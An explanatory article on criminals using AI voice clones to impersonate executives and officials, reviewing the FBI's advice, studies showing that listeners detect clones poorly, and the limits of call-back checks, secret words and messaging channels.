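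According to the indictment, the scheme usually began with an email to an employee who could approve large transfers. The supposed chief executive asked for help with a confidential transaction and had the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, which discouraged them from checking with colleagues. In phone or video calls, the men allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes their image. They then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who gave payment instructions. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported that one defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

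If prosecutors are right, criminals were already using cloned voices on calls with their victims, which goes beyond the recorded messages in the FBI's warnings. They still relied on a script and a second impostor to make their story convincing.

Police arrested the three men in Spain and Britain between June and September 2026, and all were awaiting extradition when the charges became public, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Lawyers for one said he "has no connection to this matter". No court has yet tested the allegations.

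The money may explain much of the difference. The companies' payments went to bank accounts in at least nine countries before the group allegedly converted them into cryptocurrency, which gave investigators transfers and account holders to trace. Public reports of the Wiles and Rubio impersonations mention no completed payment. Investigators in those cases may have had little more than phone numbers, a Signal account and whatever the recipients had kept.

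## How to check a message, and whether the FBI's advice is enough

The FBI advises recipients to examine the message itself by looking for misspellings and slightly altered names or web addresses, checking pictures for flaws such as distorted hands, and paying attention to tone and word choice. It also recommends precautions that don't depend on how convincing the message is: independently finding a number for the supposed sender and calling it, agreeing on a secret word with family members, and never giving anyone an authentication code.

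The FBI's advice on voices is hard to follow. In May 2025, it told people to "listen closely to the tone and word choice" to tell a known contact from a clone, "as they can sound nearly identical". When the voices are that similar, listening closely is a poor way to tell them apart. The FBI repeated this advice almost unchanged in December.

Word choice is a better clue than sound, because cloning software reads out whatever the impostor types. Some recipients spotted the Wiles impostor by the clumsy, overly formal writing. But AI can also write fluently in someone's style, as it reportedly did for the Rubio impostor, so this clue is becoming less reliable.

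### Can people hear the difference?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this using ElevenLabs clones of 220 people's voices. (Farid is the forensics specialist who commented on the Rubio case.) They played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 listeners, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

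Suppose someone with those average rates hears 100 cloned messages and 100 genuine ones. They would accept about 39 of the clones and reject about 33 of the genuine messages, so they would misjudge about 72 of the 200.

Real inboxes contain far fewer fakes. If 10 of an official's 1,000 voice messages were clones, the same listener would catch about 6 of them but also suspect about 323 genuine messages, so fewer than one in fifty of their suspicions would be right. In practice nobody would distrust a third of their messages, but a more trusting listener would also miss more clones.

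Barrington and colleagues gave another 304 people a task closer to the one a recipient faces. These listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be AI-generated. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, but made that mistake with two similar-sounding real people only 11% of the time.

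Other experiments have produced similar or worse results. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. Another 50 listeners judged 70% of the clones to be human in a further experiment, which added AI voices that didn't copy anyone. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations, which are possible clues, from all the clips, but an impostor could do the same to a recording.

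In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same clones and real voices to 172 young adults, who were right 54% of the time. In the largest study, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people playing an online game judged speech from 138 AI systems. The players did better overall, but worse on the commercial products that an impostor could easily buy.

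| Experiment | Fakes accepted as real, per 100 | Real voices judged fake, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 39 | 33 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58 | 38 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices added | 70 | 28 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 49 | 44 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 29 | 36 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 39 | 36 |

These listeners knew that some voices were fake and had nothing else to attend to, so a busy official who isn't expecting a clone will probably do worse.

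Only one of the studies here, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), used scam scripts. Its listeners classified 37.5% of clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. But the study had only 22 participants and used two generic AI voices, so the exact figure means little.

### Practice, confidence and false alarms

Training doesn't seem to help much. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, yet accuracy was 67% in their first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than fifteen. Some of that gap may be because better players kept playing. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers listen to about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards, the listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of speech,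 but they were barely better at telling them apart.

It is also unclear what people should listen for. Barrington and colleagues found that their weakest listeners relied heavily on breathing, but Ivory and colleagues found that people who reported using it as a cue did slightly better. The second result is odd because Lavan's team had removed the breaths from the clips Ivory's team used.

The FBI also advised people to contact security officials or the bureau "when in doubt". This advice is sensible, but it depends on people noticing when they should be in doubt. Ivory's listeners rated their confidence almost as high when they were wrong about a voice (3.74 out of 5) as when they were right (3.83).

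Too much doubt can also do harm, because people may ignore an official's genuine urgent message. Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the game and found that players were about as good at spotting fakes as before, but their accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They concluded that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. Some of the real clips were new, which may explain part of the fall. But Lavan and colleagues saw a similar effect with identical clips: listeners accepted 81% of the real voices when the fakes were generic AI voices, and only 62% when the fakes were clones.

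### Does it help to know the speaker?

Most of these experiments used strangers' voices, while many people on Wiles's contact list presumably knew hers. Familiarity probably helps, but it is hard to say how much.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) studied the voices of 100 public figures. Its 1,290 listeners heard two recordings at a time and judged whether they came from the same person. They answered "same" 59% of the time when one recording was a clone of the other's speaker, and only 69% of the time when both were real recordings of one person. People sound different from one interview to the next, so a slightly unfamiliar tone is poor evidence of a fake. The listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of the trials, so these results apply better to recipients who know an official vaguely from television than to close colleagues.

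In an experiment with a professor's cloned voice, participants who knew the professor correctly recognised the clone in only 37% of cases, according to the review of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). The experiment used one speaker, but the result is a reason for colleagues not to rely on their ability to hear the difference.

Barrington and colleagues suggested keeping a caller talking and asking open-ended questions, since their listeners judged longer, unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones, although the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the script from that of clip length. This approach might help on a live call, but not with a recorded message.

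### When a call-back check fails

In a call-back check, the recipient calls the official on a number that didn't come from the message and asks whether they sent it. This works however good the voice clone is, because an impostor who has only copied a voice won't be the one who answers. It also works for written messages, including texts like those Burnham received. It helped in the first Wiles case, when some recipients contacted the White House.

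Taken literally, the FBI's advice is to do this before responding to any call or message, but hardly anyone will. A more realistic rule would be to check whenever a message comes from a new number, or when the sender asks for a code, money, documents or an introduction.

The check can still fail in several ways:

- **The known account is the hijacked one.** The FBI suggests confirming new contact details through "a previously confirmed platform". If an attacker controls the official's real Signal account, a question sent there goes to the attacker, who will happily confirm. The FBI and CISA warning about thousands of stolen accounts shows that this is a practical concern. An ordinary phone call is safer than a reply in the same chat.
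- **The recipient has no known number.** A retired negotiator may never have had a cabinet secretary's number. Researching the number in the message, as the FBI also suggests, won't reveal much if software generated it. The recipient can go through a department's switchboard or an embassy, but that takes longer.
- **The recipient doesn't want to offend.** A junior official may hesitate to ask whether the secretary of state is really the secretary of state. In the alleged fraud against companies, the non-disclosure agreement gave employees another reason not to ask. Senior officials could make this easier by telling staff to call back every time and thanking them when they do.
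- **The check comes too late.** Calling back after sending a code may limit the damage, but the attacker may already have copied the contacts.

A secret word avoids the need for a second phone number. The FBI recommends a secret word only for family members, but a minister and a few close aides could use one just as well. It works less well for a large network, because two people who have never met can't have agreed on a word, and a word that hundreds of people know will leak. People shouldn't agree on the word in a chat, because an attacker with a linked device may be able to read old messages.

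The rule about authentication codes is stronger because the recipient doesn't have to work out who is asking. Even the real secretary of state has no good reason to request someone else's login code, and neither do the app's staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* includes a reminder that genuine support services don't request verification codes inside the app.

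The rule needs to be broader, though. In its May and December notices, the FBI told people not to share two-factor codes, but it did not mention QR codes that link a device to an account or the backup recovery keys that Russian attackers later sought. Someone could follow the advice exactly and still give an attacker access to their account.

The FBI's advice on contact details also leaves a gap. The FBI told people never to share an associate's details with anyone they have "met only online or over the phone", but an impostor may pose as someone the target has met in person, perhaps once at a conference. The next sentence of the advice covers people the target knows "well" who get in touch from a new number. Often, though, the target has met a cabinet secretary but doesn't know them well. It would be simpler to ask the associate before giving their details to anyone.

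### Wyden's criticism

In June 2025, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, also criticised the FBI's advice, but for being too basic. FBI agents had briefed more than 140 Senate staff on phone security in mid-June, after the Wiles case and the shootings of two Minnesota state legislators. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Wyden said the agents had mostly told staff to avoid suspicious links and public wifi, turn off Bluetooth, update their phones and restart them regularly.

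In a letter to FBI director Kash Patel on 30 June, he called this "insufficient" against foreign spies. Some commercial spyware is "zero-click", meaning that it can infect a phone without the owner doing anything, so careful habits won't stop it. Wyden wanted future briefings to cover four measures:

1. Turning on Apple's Lockdown Mode or Google's Advanced Protection Mode, which restrict some phone functions to leave attackers fewer ways in.
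2. Blocking online ads, which can deliver malware.
3. Disabling the advertising ID that helps companies track a phone.
4. Opting out of data brokers' lists, so that these companies can't sell an official's personal details.

The first proposal has good support. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley told Krebs on Security that the protective modes should be the default for members of Congress and their staff. Citizen Lab had documented Lockdown Mode stopping a zero-click attack in 2023. Wyden acknowledged that the FBI had recommended all these precautions in various earlier advisories, but complained that it hadn't put them together clearly and urgently for the people most at risk.

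The FBI does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Neither Krebs on Security nor Cybersecurity Dive reported a reply.

Wyden was right about spyware, but his proposals would do little for someone who has just received a message from a Wiles impersonator. They protect the phone from which an impostor might steal contacts, but don't help the people on that contact list judge a message from a new number. Lockdown Mode also can't stop someone from reading out a code. It is uncertain whether spyware had anything to do with the Wiles case. According to Krebs on Security, the impostor seemed to want money and wasn't particularly sophisticated.

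The proposal on data brokers is the most relevant to impersonation. Wyden argued that it could hinder spyware that requires a lawmaker's phone number, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An impostor needs a number too, but opting out of data brokers won't remove an official's number from a colleague's stolen address book.

### Signal and official channels

In response to the Rubio case, Farid told Hudson and Natanson that officials shouldn't conduct government business on Signal or other channels he called "insecure".

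Calling Signal "insecure" is confusing because the app has strong encryption, and Hudson and Natanson reported that officials keep using it for that reason. Ordinary text messages would be worse for private conversations. Farid's argument makes more sense as a point about identity, which Signal doesn't verify. The same weakness can cause trouble without an impostor. In March 2025 Michael Waltz, then national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group discussing attack plans in Yemen. The journalist could read the group's messages even though the encryption worked.

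A government-run channel could deal with both problems if administrators created the accounts, matched each one to a real employee and controlled who could join. Outsiders could then no longer impersonate Marco Rubio just by typing his name. If staff expected official requests only on that channel, a sudden invitation to Signal would be a warning sign. Signal's newer "Name not verified" notice does less, because it only reminds recipients to check the name themselves.

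An official channel would protect conversations between colleagues better than those with outsiders, and none of the Rubio impersonator's known targets worked for the State Department. To include such people, governments would have to share a directory or give outsiders accounts, and an attacker could still trick a real user into handing over access. Officials also have friends, relatives and former colleagues who will never be on a government system.

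For first contact between governments, the older method of checking through an embassy may be enough. A foreign leader's aide could have an embassy confirm the number before anyone starts texting. The British embassy did contact the White House about the messages Burnham received, but only after he had replied.
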